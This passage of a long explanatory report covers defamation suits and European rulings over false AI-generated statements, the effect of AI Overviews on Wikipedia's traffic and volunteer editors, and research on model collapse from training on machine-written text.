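The case brought by Wolf River Electric, a solar company, avoids the weaknesses in Walters's. The company says that Google's AI Overviews described a lawsuit by the state attorney general that never existed, and cited pages that didn't mention one. In March 2025 a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what they had read on Google. The company first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, then estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million, which is harder to believe. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on The Volokh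 Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, Eugene Volokh calls the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses. The January ruling concerned only where to hold the trial. Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court and waited almost three months.

In his second, more ambitious suit, Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including that he had assaulted a minor, shot a man in the leg and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. Starbuck had complained publicly since December 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him shortly before the first of the 22 statements. The judge found it possible that the responsible people knew about the problem, could have fixed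 it and did nothing.

Starbuck also cites text that he says a Google AI tool produced. According to that text, false claims about him had reached 2,843,917 users, and Google had deliberately built in a bias against people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the same AI he accuses of constantly making things up. The judge called the theory "sensational" but refused to dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence, because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. The letters are much better evidence than the AI output, which is very weak because models' explanations of themselves are unreliable.

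Keene also relies on three complaints that he says he made in 2025. He says that Google apologized but the false overviews continued until late September 2026. He must prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure, someone prominent in one particular matter. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint of 14 October quotes a July overview calling him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a September one calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, and the conviction was later expunged, but he says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin.

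These examples show a difficulty with using complaints to prove fault. Google may correct the false claim about the life sentence, and the model may write a different false claim a year later. It isn't obvious that knowing about the first amounts to knowing about the second, and no court has ruled on the question.

A Grokipedia entry would be simpler in this respect, because it stays at one address and the complaint can identify the exact passage. But Grok processes the correction requests, so possibly no person at the company learns of them. If fault depends on what people knew, a company could benefit from automating its handling of complaints. Courts might reject this defense, because the Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice. Someone in Savage's position would still be wise to write to the company's lawyers as well as fill in the form.

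### The case against Wikipedia's editors in India

Section 230 doesn't apply abroad, and the most serious recent test of a host's protection came from India. In 2024 the news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued the Wikimedia Foundation for 20 million rupees, about $240,000, over how its English Wikipedia article described it. The Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to disclose information about three people who had edited the article, and a judge warned that he could ask the government to block Wikipedia in the country.

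When the Foundation didn't hand over the information, the judge issued a contempt of court notice. The Foundation appealed, and the two sides reached an agreement. As Newslaundry's *Delhi High Court orders Wikipedia to remove edits on ANI page* (2025) reports, the Foundation served the legal papers on the three editors itself, so that ANI didn't learn who they were.

The court also objected to a Wikipedia article about the lawsuit, and the Foundation took it offline in October 2024. The following April, a judge ordered the removal of the disputed statements about ANI. India's Supreme Court set aside that order later that month and, in May, overturned the order against the article about the lawsuit as "disproportionate", according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court reverses takedown order against Wikimedia on free speech grounds* (2025).

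The Foundation has therefore won most of its appeals, but the suit was still pending in March 2026. That month, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Wikimedia Foundation Inc* (2026) recorded separate lawyers for another defendant, probably one of the editors. The agreement kept the editors' names from ANI but did not keep them out of the lawsuit. Volunteers who write about powerful organizations now know that they can be summoned to court even over a sentence with a footnote. Some will probably choose other subjects, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

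### Correcting personal data in Europe

European law lets people complain without having to prove fault. Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can require an organization that handles their personal data to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. National authorities deal with complaints and can fine organizations that break the rules.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has tested this right on chatbots. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but not correct it. In March 2025 the group filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his sons. The answer was more frightening because it correctly gave his number of children and his home town.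 OpenAI's newer models, which search the web, no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

The right to correction is much easier to apply to an encyclopedia than to a language model. An editor can change a wrong birthday in a Wikipedia entry in a minute, and Grokipedia's owner could do the same. A model has no record of the birthday to edit, only numerical settings that make some answers more likely than others. A company can retrain the model or filter its output, but the error may still come back.

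Companies can't use the GDPR in this way because it protects only natural persons. Two German publishers instead sued under German personality law, which protects a company's reputation, after an AI Overview linked them to scams and subscription traps. The model had apparently mixed them up with other businesses. A Munich regional court ruled largely in their favor on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

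A Munich court held that an AI Overview was Google's own content, so Google couldn't claim the protection that EU law gives to hosts and search engines. The overview did more than list links. It had its own introduction, sections on typical scams and advice on what to do, and PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that this structure came from none of the cited pages. Google must stop making the false claims or risk fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. DW's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

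A few days later, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view, saying that users understand an overview as a summary of other people's pages and that Google only provides the technical means. The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). But that case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier ruling. Also, someone who reads that a company is a scam may not care who wrote the summary. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by late October a second German court had treated an AI answer as the platform's own speech.

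### The labelling rule

The EU's AI Act deals with disclosure, not compensation. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine generated it. This requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

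This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed other parts of the act this year, mainly the rules for high-risk systems. They also gave makers of existing systems a few more months to meet a separate duty under Article 50 to mark AI output so that software can detect it.

Grokipedia probably can't use the exemption, because no person approves each entry. Its captions credit Grok with checking the entries, not with writing them. A Wikipedia editor who publishes a reviewed translation has a stronger claim to the exemption. The act's duties also don't cover personal, non-professional use of AI.

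The exemption gives publishers a reason to put a person in charge, though they could do so cheaply by having someone skim a thousand articles a day. In any case, the label does little for the subject of a false entry. The Munich court pointed out that the act lets such people only complain to a regulator.

### Would publisher liability reach volunteers?

The argument for treating AI companies as publishers is that otherwise nobody is legally responsible for a false sentence. A libelled person can sue a newspaper or, with difficulty, a Wikipedia editor, but nobody can sue a model. The company chose the instructions and the sources, and it profits from the result. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) makes this case for American courts. Liability would also encourage companies to check that a cited page supports a claim before they publish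 the claim. That check would have stopped the overviews about Keene and Wolf River.

Opponents reply that companies would respond by refusing to say anything critical about anyone, even if it is true. Defenders of Wikipedia also worry that a rule aimed at Google would hurt a nonprofit that depends on volunteers.

A rule that holds companies liable only for what their own models write would not affect most of Wikipedia. The Munich court described an overview as text that selects, combines and arranges material from several sources, which is also true of a Wikipedia article. But volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and the Foundation only hosts them. The Foundation would lose that defense if it published model-written text itself. The article summaries it planned to test in 2025 would have made it the author of any libel they contained, so the editors' objections to them helped it legally.

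Volunteers who use AI would face more risk. An editor who publishes a machine translation is responsible for it, including any false accusation the model added and she missed. She has much less money than Google and no legal department. The English and German rules requiring a full check of translations therefore protect editors as well as readers.

I think the indirect danger to Wikipedia is greater, because courts and legislatures angry at large platforms may weaken the legal protection of all hosts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in a post collected under Techdirt's *Section 230*, argues that the law was valuable mainly because it ended baseless suits at the earliest moment. Google can afford years of litigation over a single sentence, but the Wikimedia Foundation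 would have to pay for it out of donations.

Liability could instead begin when a company receives a specific complaint and fails to check it. The Munich court suggested something close to this when it expected Google to compare a disputed overview with its sources after a complaint, even if the error wasn't obvious. The same rule would be risky for Wikipedia, because organizations can also complain about accurate criticism, and a cautious host would remove it. Removing an AI Overview harms readers less, since they still have the search results below it.

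## Do AI answers draw readers and editors away from Wikipedia?

Wikipedia often appears in the search results below an AI Overview, but readers who already have an answer have less reason to scroll down to it. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation warned that with fewer visitors, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" and fewer people may donate, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Articles would then go out of date, and so would the AI answers that draw on them.

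There is good evidence that AI answers replace some visits to Wikipedia. The evidence on whether Wikipedia loses editors as a result is mixed, and hardly anyone has tested the effect on donations or on the articles.

### How much traffic Wikipedia has lost

The Foundation's best-known figure is that people viewed about 8 percent fewer Wikipedia pages in 2025 than in the same months of 2024. This figure depends on telling people from bots, which is getting harder. Human traffic seemed to surge in May and June 2025, but the Foundation found that much of the increase came from bots built to look like people, and it revised its counts. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, count more than 88 billion views by bots in 2025.

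In its draft plan for 2026–27, published in April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) says that page views and visits from Google are still falling and calls this a structural shift. The plan gives no newer percentage. Nearly 90 percent of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, so the site has few other sources of readers.

The decline looks worse over a longer period, but AI explains less of it. Similarweb's estimates, cited in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, show Wikipedia's monthly visits falling by 1.16 billion, or 22.7 percent, between March 2022 and March 2025. That period began eight months before ChatGPT appeared and two years before AI Overviews did. Of the 50 information sites in the comparison, 36 lost traffic. According to an analysis in The Signpost, the decline comes from younger people now scrolling through fragments instead of searching and reading, and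 AI summaries are probably not the main cause. Traffic totals cannot separate the two explanations.

### What happened when AI Overviews arrived

Google gave AI Overviews to all its American users in May 2024 but did not start bringing them to the European Union until March 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to estimate how the overviews affected traffic to English Wikipedia. They matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and 530,873 with their French versions. They counted visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 using Wikimedia's monthly data on how readers reached each article.

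They used difference-in-differences, the method from the WikiVault study, with the German and French articles as the unaffected group. For example, if search visits to the German article on volcanoes fell by 10 percent after the launch, visits to the English article should also have fallen by about 10 percent without AI Overviews, say from 10,000 to 9,000. If English visits actually fell to 8,500, they would attribute the other 500 lost visits to the overviews.

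Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan model the expected number of visits as exp(α + δ + β), where α is the article's usual popularity in that language, δ is whatever affected both languages that month, and β applies only to English articles after the launch. β was −0.0561 compared with German, a fall of 5.45 percent, and −0.0494 compared with French, a fall of 4.82 percent. Popular articles count for more in these estimates because they wanted to know the effect on total traffic.

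After the launch, the English articles received about 1.85 billion search visits a month. Without the overviews, they would have received roughly 100 million more a month. That is less than a tenth of the monthly loss in Similarweb's figures, although those cover all languages and a longer period.

The direction of the effect seems fairly secure. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan pretended that the launch had happened in March 2024, two months early, they found no drop in English traffic relative to German or French. But the languages had drifted apart a little even before the launch. The result holds if later monthly drifts were at most 40 percent as large as the biggest pre-launch drift in the comparison with German, and 35 percent in the comparison with French. If they were larger, the true effect could be zero.

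The size of the effect is less certain. The April 2026 version of the same study estimated a fall of about 15 percent, using all page views instead of search visits and a different set of languages. It also compared the number of views lost instead of the percentage, which matters a great deal when English articles have many more readers to lose. The study's own averages show the problem:

| Edition | Daily views per article before 22 March 2024 | Daily views afterwards | Views lost | Share lost |
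|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | 242 | 17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | 23 | 9% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | 10 | 10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | 19 | 27% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | 45 | 38% |

English articles lost by far the most views, but Hindi and Indonesian ones lost a larger share of theirs. The revised version compares percentages, which is fairer, and still shows a 16.5 percent fall for English articles compared with Japanese ones over a shorter period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect, because the English and Japanese editions have such different audiences.

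Google disputes that referrals, the visits that arrive from search, are the right measure, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* reports Google's general position that clicks from search to websites have stayed about the same from year to year and that their quality has risen. Google's total could hold steady while Wikipedia's share of it shrinks, so both sides could be right.

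### Why the loss per answer may be larger

The 5 percent figure is an average over all visits to English Wikipedia from search, and most of the searches probably never showed an overview. Many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and independent audits found overviews on only about 18 percent of Google searches. If overviews appeared on one in five of the searches that would have led to Wikipedia, a 5 percent fall in total visits would mean that about one in four searches with an overview no longer produced a visit. Nobody outside Google can do this calculation properly, because the public data don't show which searches had an overview.

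A Pew study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults found that people were about half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared. But Google shows summaries mostly for questions with short answers, and people might not have clicked on a link in many of those searches anyway.

Wikipedia also loses views of the pages that visitors would have opened next. About 40 percent of its traffic comes from people following links between articles, so someone who never arrives at the article on volcanoes doesn't go on to read about Pompeii. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not count these lost views.

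Their data also end in December 2024. Since then Google has expanded AI Overviews to most of the world and added AI Mode, so the loss is probably larger now.

### Do fewer readers mean fewer editors?

Wikipedia has no advertising, so it loses no revenue directly when people visit less. AI answers that spread its content elsewhere could even count as a success, since the project's goal is to make knowledge free. The Foundation estimates that about 5 billion people use Wikipedia's content in some form, but only 1.5 billion a month read it on Wikipedia itself.

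Wikipedia's editors and donors come from its readers, so a loss of readers could reduce both. The Wikimedia Foundation counts about 273,000 editors, or 0.02 percent of readers, and 7.7 million donors, or 0.5 percent. If the number of readers fell by 8 percent and editors and donors fell in proportion, Wikipedia would lose about 22,000 editors and 600,000 donors. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people who only want a date or the height of a mountain seem the least likely to start editing. Some editors, though, started after looking something up and noticing a mistake.

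Losing readers could also discourage the editors who remain. The best evidence comes from China, where the government blocked Wikipedia in 2005. Zhang and Zhu found in 2011 that Chinese Wikipedia contributors outside the mainland, who could still edit, cut their contributions by about 43 percent on average. The block removed a large part of their audience and many fellow editors at once, so a 5 percent fall in search traffic would have a much weaker effect. Wagner and Jiang, in *Death by AI*, think the threat is psychological. Their view that volunteers will hold back because they feel less needed and see AI as competition is plausible, but it is a prediction.

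Matsui's *Cross-Platform and Cross-Lingual Dynamics of Wikipedia Sharing and Contribution* notes that earlier studies found that attention from social media rarely leads to edits. This suggests that losing casual visitors may not reduce editing much. But a link on Reddit typically brings people for a day or two, whereas Google has sent Wikipedia a steady stream of potential editors for two decades.

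Researchers have also looked for changes in editing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Reeves and colleagues review work that compared articles similar to what ChatGPT could write with articles that were not. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits than the others. This supports the idea that people use a chatbot in place of Wikipedia when it can tell them the same thing. It doesn't show how much Wikipedia lost overall, because some editors may have moved to subjects that ChatGPT covered badly.

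Reeves and colleagues' data, which end in July 2025, show little lasting change after ChatGPT's release. But a gradual fall in recruitment might take years to show up, since experienced volunteers make most of the edits.

### Biographies with a Grokipedia entry

Leung and Strumpf, two economists at Wake Forest University, studied about 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, of which roughly 170,000 had an entry on Grokipedia when it launched. Bayer and Mitchsavl report that the biographies with an entry gained views and edits after the launch compared with similar ones without, the opposite of what the Foundation fears.

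Grokipedia had mostly covered famous people, so simply comparing biographies with and without an entry would have been misleading. Leung and Strumpf therefore paired each biography that had an entry with the most similar one that didn't, within the same field, such as sports or politics. They judged similarity by earlier views, editing history, long-run readership and page features. They combined these using the Mahalanobis distance, which puts the measures on a common scale and avoids double-counting information when two measures tend to rise together. They then compared how views and edits changed within the pairs.

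Wikipedia articles that differed more from their Grokipedia versions gained more edits. Leung and Strumpf think Grokipedia drew attention to these articles and gave editors new material or a reason to improve them. They point to one edit that seems to have used information from Grokipedia.

The study covers only the three weeks from 27 October to 16 November 2025, when Grokipedia was in the news. Grokipedia had more than two million visits on 28 October and then lost much of its audience. Some of the extra editing on Wikipedia probably came from curious Wikipedians checking their articles against the new rival, and that editing would not last.

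The increase in views is harder to explain. Grokipedia had a little over 500,000 visits a day in its first week, spread over about 885,000 entries, while Wikipedia has averaged about 508 million page views a day over the past decade. So few visits seem unlikely to have noticeably raised the readership of 170,000 biographies. The pairs may have differed in ways the matching missed. For example, Grokipedia might have included more people who were about to be in the news.

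The result is also weak evidence about the effect of AI Overviews. People have to open another website to read a Grokipedia entry, but an overview appears during a search that might otherwise have ended at Wikipedia. The study is therefore better evidence that a rival encyclopedia can prompt a response from Wikipedia's editors than that AI answers don't take away its readers.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

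Contributions fell sharply at Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Two 2024 studies examined what happened there after ChatGPT appeared.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to the other sites. Posts by experienced and inexperienced users fell about equally, and the quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change. So ChatGPT wasn't just replacing beginners' questions that others had already answered.

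Burtch, Lee and Chen also found that visits and questions fell on Stack Overflow, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well. In their data, however, newer users were the most likely to leave. They found no decline in Reddit's communities for programmers, and suggest that social ties between members protected those communities.

Stack Overflow was unusually exposed to AI answers because asking a question there is a contribution. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the site gets one fewer question, and nobody writes a public answer. Most people who look something up on Wikipedia were never going to add anything, so Wikipedia can lose many visits without losing an editor.

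Wikipedia's experienced editors also know one another and argue for years over the same pages, which makes them more like the Reddit communities. Newcomers lack these ties, so if Burtch, Lee and Chen are right, AI answers would mainly draw away the people Wikipedia already has trouble keeping.

### What the remedies have yielded

Wikimedia Enterprise, the remedy that has brought in money, sells companies a fast and reliable feed of Wikipedia's content. Anyone can copy the text for free, so customers pay for convenience. Google signed up in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too.

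The Foundation also wants heavy users to pay because they are expensive to serve. Bots make up 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, according to the Foundation's slides. People mostly read popular pages, and servers near them keep copies ready. Crawlers, the bots that collect pages in bulk, also request obscure pages, which the main data center has to supply. The Foundation's 2026–27 plan is to move more commercial bots onto the paid service.

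Paid access can cover some of the costs that donations cover now, but it doesn't bring back readers who might become editors. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski (2026) calls for a wider "mission" that would pool investment, set rules for reusing the content and develop AI tools for the Wikimedia projects.

Attribution, or visibly crediting Wikipedia when an AI answer uses it, is meant to bring people back. *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the Foundation released attribution guidelines in 2026 and featured the problem in July at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference. The Foundation's targets are modest. It wants at least four companies to agree to feature its content prominently, and a way to count the readers who arrive from sites that follow the guidelines (Datta, 2026,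 *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*). Until it has that count, nobody can tell whether credit brings visitors.

The easiest remedy to request is links to Wikipedia, which Google's overviews already include often. Fortune (2025) describes research in which Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together received 15 percent of the overviews' citations, and overviews were more likely than ordinary results to link to Wikipedia. English Wikipedia still lost search traffic when overviews arrived, so visits from those links did not make up for the loss. More prominent links might bring more visits, but readers will always click less when the answer satisfies them.

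Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that platforms could also share revenue with their sources. One method, the Shapley value, pays each source according to how much it improves the answer, averaged over all the combinations of sources the model could have used. If an answer draws on Wikipedia and a news site that say nearly the same thing, neither adds much when the other is present, so they would split the credit. This is still a proposal, and a company would have to disclose a lot about how it builds its answers before anyone could check the payments.

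The Wikimedia Foundation is trying to depend less on Google. It wants 4 million new app installs, because app users read far more pages a month than visitors to the mobile site. It also wants more readers to open accounts, and it aims to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10 percent by the end of December 2026, a target that assumes Google will keep sending it fewer readers.

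## Does machine-written text degrade the data that later models learn from?

If volunteers write less, more of the text that later models learn from will come from other models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled more than 5 million webpages and found that the share containing some machine-written text had already risen from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25 percent by August 2026.

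A Grokipedia page gave a bad source for the death of Feist's father. A company could train its next model on that page, or a chatbot could fetch it while answering a question about Feist. A Wikipedia editor could also copy the line into her biography there, and other models, which rely heavily on Wikipedia, would then pick it up. Many studies cover training, some cover retrieval, and very few cover errors that pass through Wikipedia.

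### A hundred heights

The main worry is that models trained on the output of earlier models will lose accuracy and variety over successive generations. Researchers call this loss model collapse.

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to them. The curve is defined by two numbers, the mean and the variance, which measures how spread out the heights are. She discards the measurements, has a computer draw 100 new heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

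Suppose a statistician fits a normal curve to 100 heights, draws 100 new heights from that curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. She estimates each variance by averaging the squared distances between the 100 heights and their own mean. Measuring from the sample's own mean instead of the true mean makes the estimate slightly too small, by a factor of 99/100 on average. Each new curve starts from the smaller variance and loses another 1 percent, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the original. Very tall and very short people have almost vanished from the data. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, because each sample's mean is slightly off and nothing corrects the error.

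Dividing by 99 instead of 100, as statisticians usually do, makes the variance estimate right on average, but the variance still shrinks in most runs and grows in a few. Each estimate is roughly as likely to be too big as too small, and a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance eventually falls to zero even with this correction.

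Rare facts can disappear when models learn from machine-written text. If a fact appears in one out of every 100 sentences, a random sample of 100 sentences has about a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tried this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text. Then they split the collection into short blocks and had the model write a continuation of each, producing an artificial copy of the same size. They trained the next model on the copy and repeated the process for nine generations.

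"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which each generation of a language model was trained on text produced by the one before it. Each generation was scored by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. The first round of training, on real text, cut perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on model-generated text raised it again. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about churches, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

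In a second version of the experiment, each generation's training data included a random 10 percent of the original text, and performance got only slightly worse.

The experiment shows that the effect occurs in language models, but it is weak evidence of how fast this would happen in practice. The model it used, OPT-125m, is very small. Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model each time, because training new ones from scratch would have used too much energy. And they generated text with a method that favors the most likely wording, which reduces variety.

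### Keeping the originals

Companies don't delete their old data before training a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when new machine-written text is added to the old data instead of replacing it.

In one experiment, researchers trained small language models from scratch on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated as many stories as the collection contained. In one version, these replaced the previous stories, and the next model's error on held-back stories rose with every round. In the other, the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, and the error stayed level or fell. Both results held for all four models tested, which had between 9 million and 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

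The heights example shows why. If the researcher keeps all her measurements and adds 100 artificial heights each round, the new heights are only a tenth of the total by round 10, so they do little damage, and even less in later rounds. The expected share of variance lost in round *t* is 1/(100*t*²), and the sum of these losses never exceeds about 1.6 percent. If she instead discards the old heights but draws a bigger artificial sample each time, the loss in round *t* is 1/(100*t*), and the sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

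| Rounds | Old heights discarded, 100 new ones drawn | Old heights discarded, sample grows by 100 each round | Old heights kept, 100 new ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 92.8% | 98.4% |

*Expected variance as a share of the original*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models, which predict one quantity as a weighted sum of others. Error grows without limit when artificial data replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed level when artificial data is added to it.

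The tests by Gerstgrasser and colleagues are still weak evidence about encyclopedias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote *TinyStories*, so even the "original" data was machine-written, and stories at a kindergarten reading level contain few rare facts to lose. Their image experiment, which trained models on 200,000 photographs of faces, is less reassuring because the error rose slowly even when they kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses and accessories, and an encyclopedia consists largely of details like these.

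### What researchers mean by collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that when as little as 1 percent of the training data is synthetic (made by a model), adding more data can stop improving the model. Their proof covers regression, a simpler task than writing text.

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others count only error that grows forever. In one test, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran the test called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues used the term to mean that extra data stops helping,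 which could happen to a model that still works well.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that a catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely, because companies keep their old data, add to it and filter it more carefully each year. They still expect models to lose some rare data, but say it's unclear how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on the *TinyStories* experiments, so this is not an independent assessment of them.

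*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (October 2025) reported a larger test and found that a single round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse, even at large scale. The type of text mattered a lot. Models did fine on a mixture of natural text and text that a model had rephrased, but textbook-style text composed by a model often made them worse, even when most of the mixture was natural.

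Machine-written encyclopedias contain both kinds of text. A Grokipedia entry adapted from Wikipedia is close to rephrasing, so it adds little as training data but probably does little harm. The encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had models write from memory is closer to the textbook kind. Grok's own rewrites fall in between, because Grok works from retrieved pages but also adds inferences. Nobody seems to have trained a model with and without Grokipedia to measure the difference.

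One way to avoid the damage may be to make sure that the text comes, even if indirectly, from good sources. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as a network in which some learn from others. In this theory, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learned only from stable sources. It collapses if unstable data can reach it through any chain of models.

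Another way to prevent the decline in model quality is to check synthetic text before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that researchers have often found that filtering prevents the decline and sometimes improves the model. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system that generates many questions, picks a small share of them, and gets answers from a strong checker. It then trains each new model on all the checked answers so far, starting from the same base model every time so that errors can't build up in the model itself.

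Checking works best when a program can run the code or test the answer. Checking whether a little-known singer's father died in 2021 is much harder, because it requires a reliable published source.

Reviews of the subject mostly recommend keeping enough real data in the training mixture, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses this. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies have large stores of text from before machine writing spread. Those stores will protect models' accuracy on subjects such as medieval churches, but they contain nothing about the elections, deaths and discoveries of 2026. Models have to learn about those from newer text, and Wikipedia's volunteers write some of the best of it.

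### Why a better score on code doesn't settle the matter

New models are getting better at predicting real text, according to figures that companies have published. If machine-written text were already ruining training data, they should be getting worse.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the main stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50 percent gives 0.69 and 10 percent gives 2.30. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity,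 is the average over a long text, and lower is better.

OpenAI gave figures for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, that the models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

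Loss improved fastest in the year when the web contained the most machine-written text, which is good evidence against the idea that training is breaking down. But it doesn't show that machine-written text is harmless, because companies also selected their data and improved their methods during that time, which could hide some damage.

The result is even weaker evidence about encyclopedic facts. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and a model can become much better at predicting code without being able to state when someone's father died. Loss is also an average, so common patterns dominate it. A model could lose facts about thousands of obscure villages and barely score worse, even on ordinary prose. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argue that averages can hold steady while performance on rare cases gets worse.

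Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures also leave out everything a model learns after pretraining, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He mentions a worry that the sudden acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

Measuring perplexity on code may matter less than it seems for judging a model's general ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied how the abilities of publicly downloadable models changed over time at a given perplexity, and got much the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. But general ability is different from knowledge of rare facts. A direct test would be to ask one company's successive pretrained models about thousands of little-known facts, grouped by how often each appears in old text. If machine-written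 text were pushing out rare knowledge, the newer models would do worse on the rarest group first.

### When chatbots read other models' writing

Retrieval can spread an error much faster than training can. A chatbot can retrieve a page the day it appears and repeat a false sentence from it in an answer.

In the Ahrefs count, Grokipedia had 356,000 AI citations and Wikipedia had about 70 times as many. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many visits as Grokipedia. Grokipedia therefore got about 23 times as many AI citations per search visit as Wikipedia.

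Google's AI Overviews cited Grokipedia much less than ChatGPT did. Law thinks this is because the overviews depend heavily on ordinary search rankings, where Grokipedia's average position was about 41, compared with 12 for Wikipedia. Ahrefs sells tools that track citations in AI answers, so it benefits from interest in the subject. Its count dates from March 2026, before Grokipedia stopped updating.

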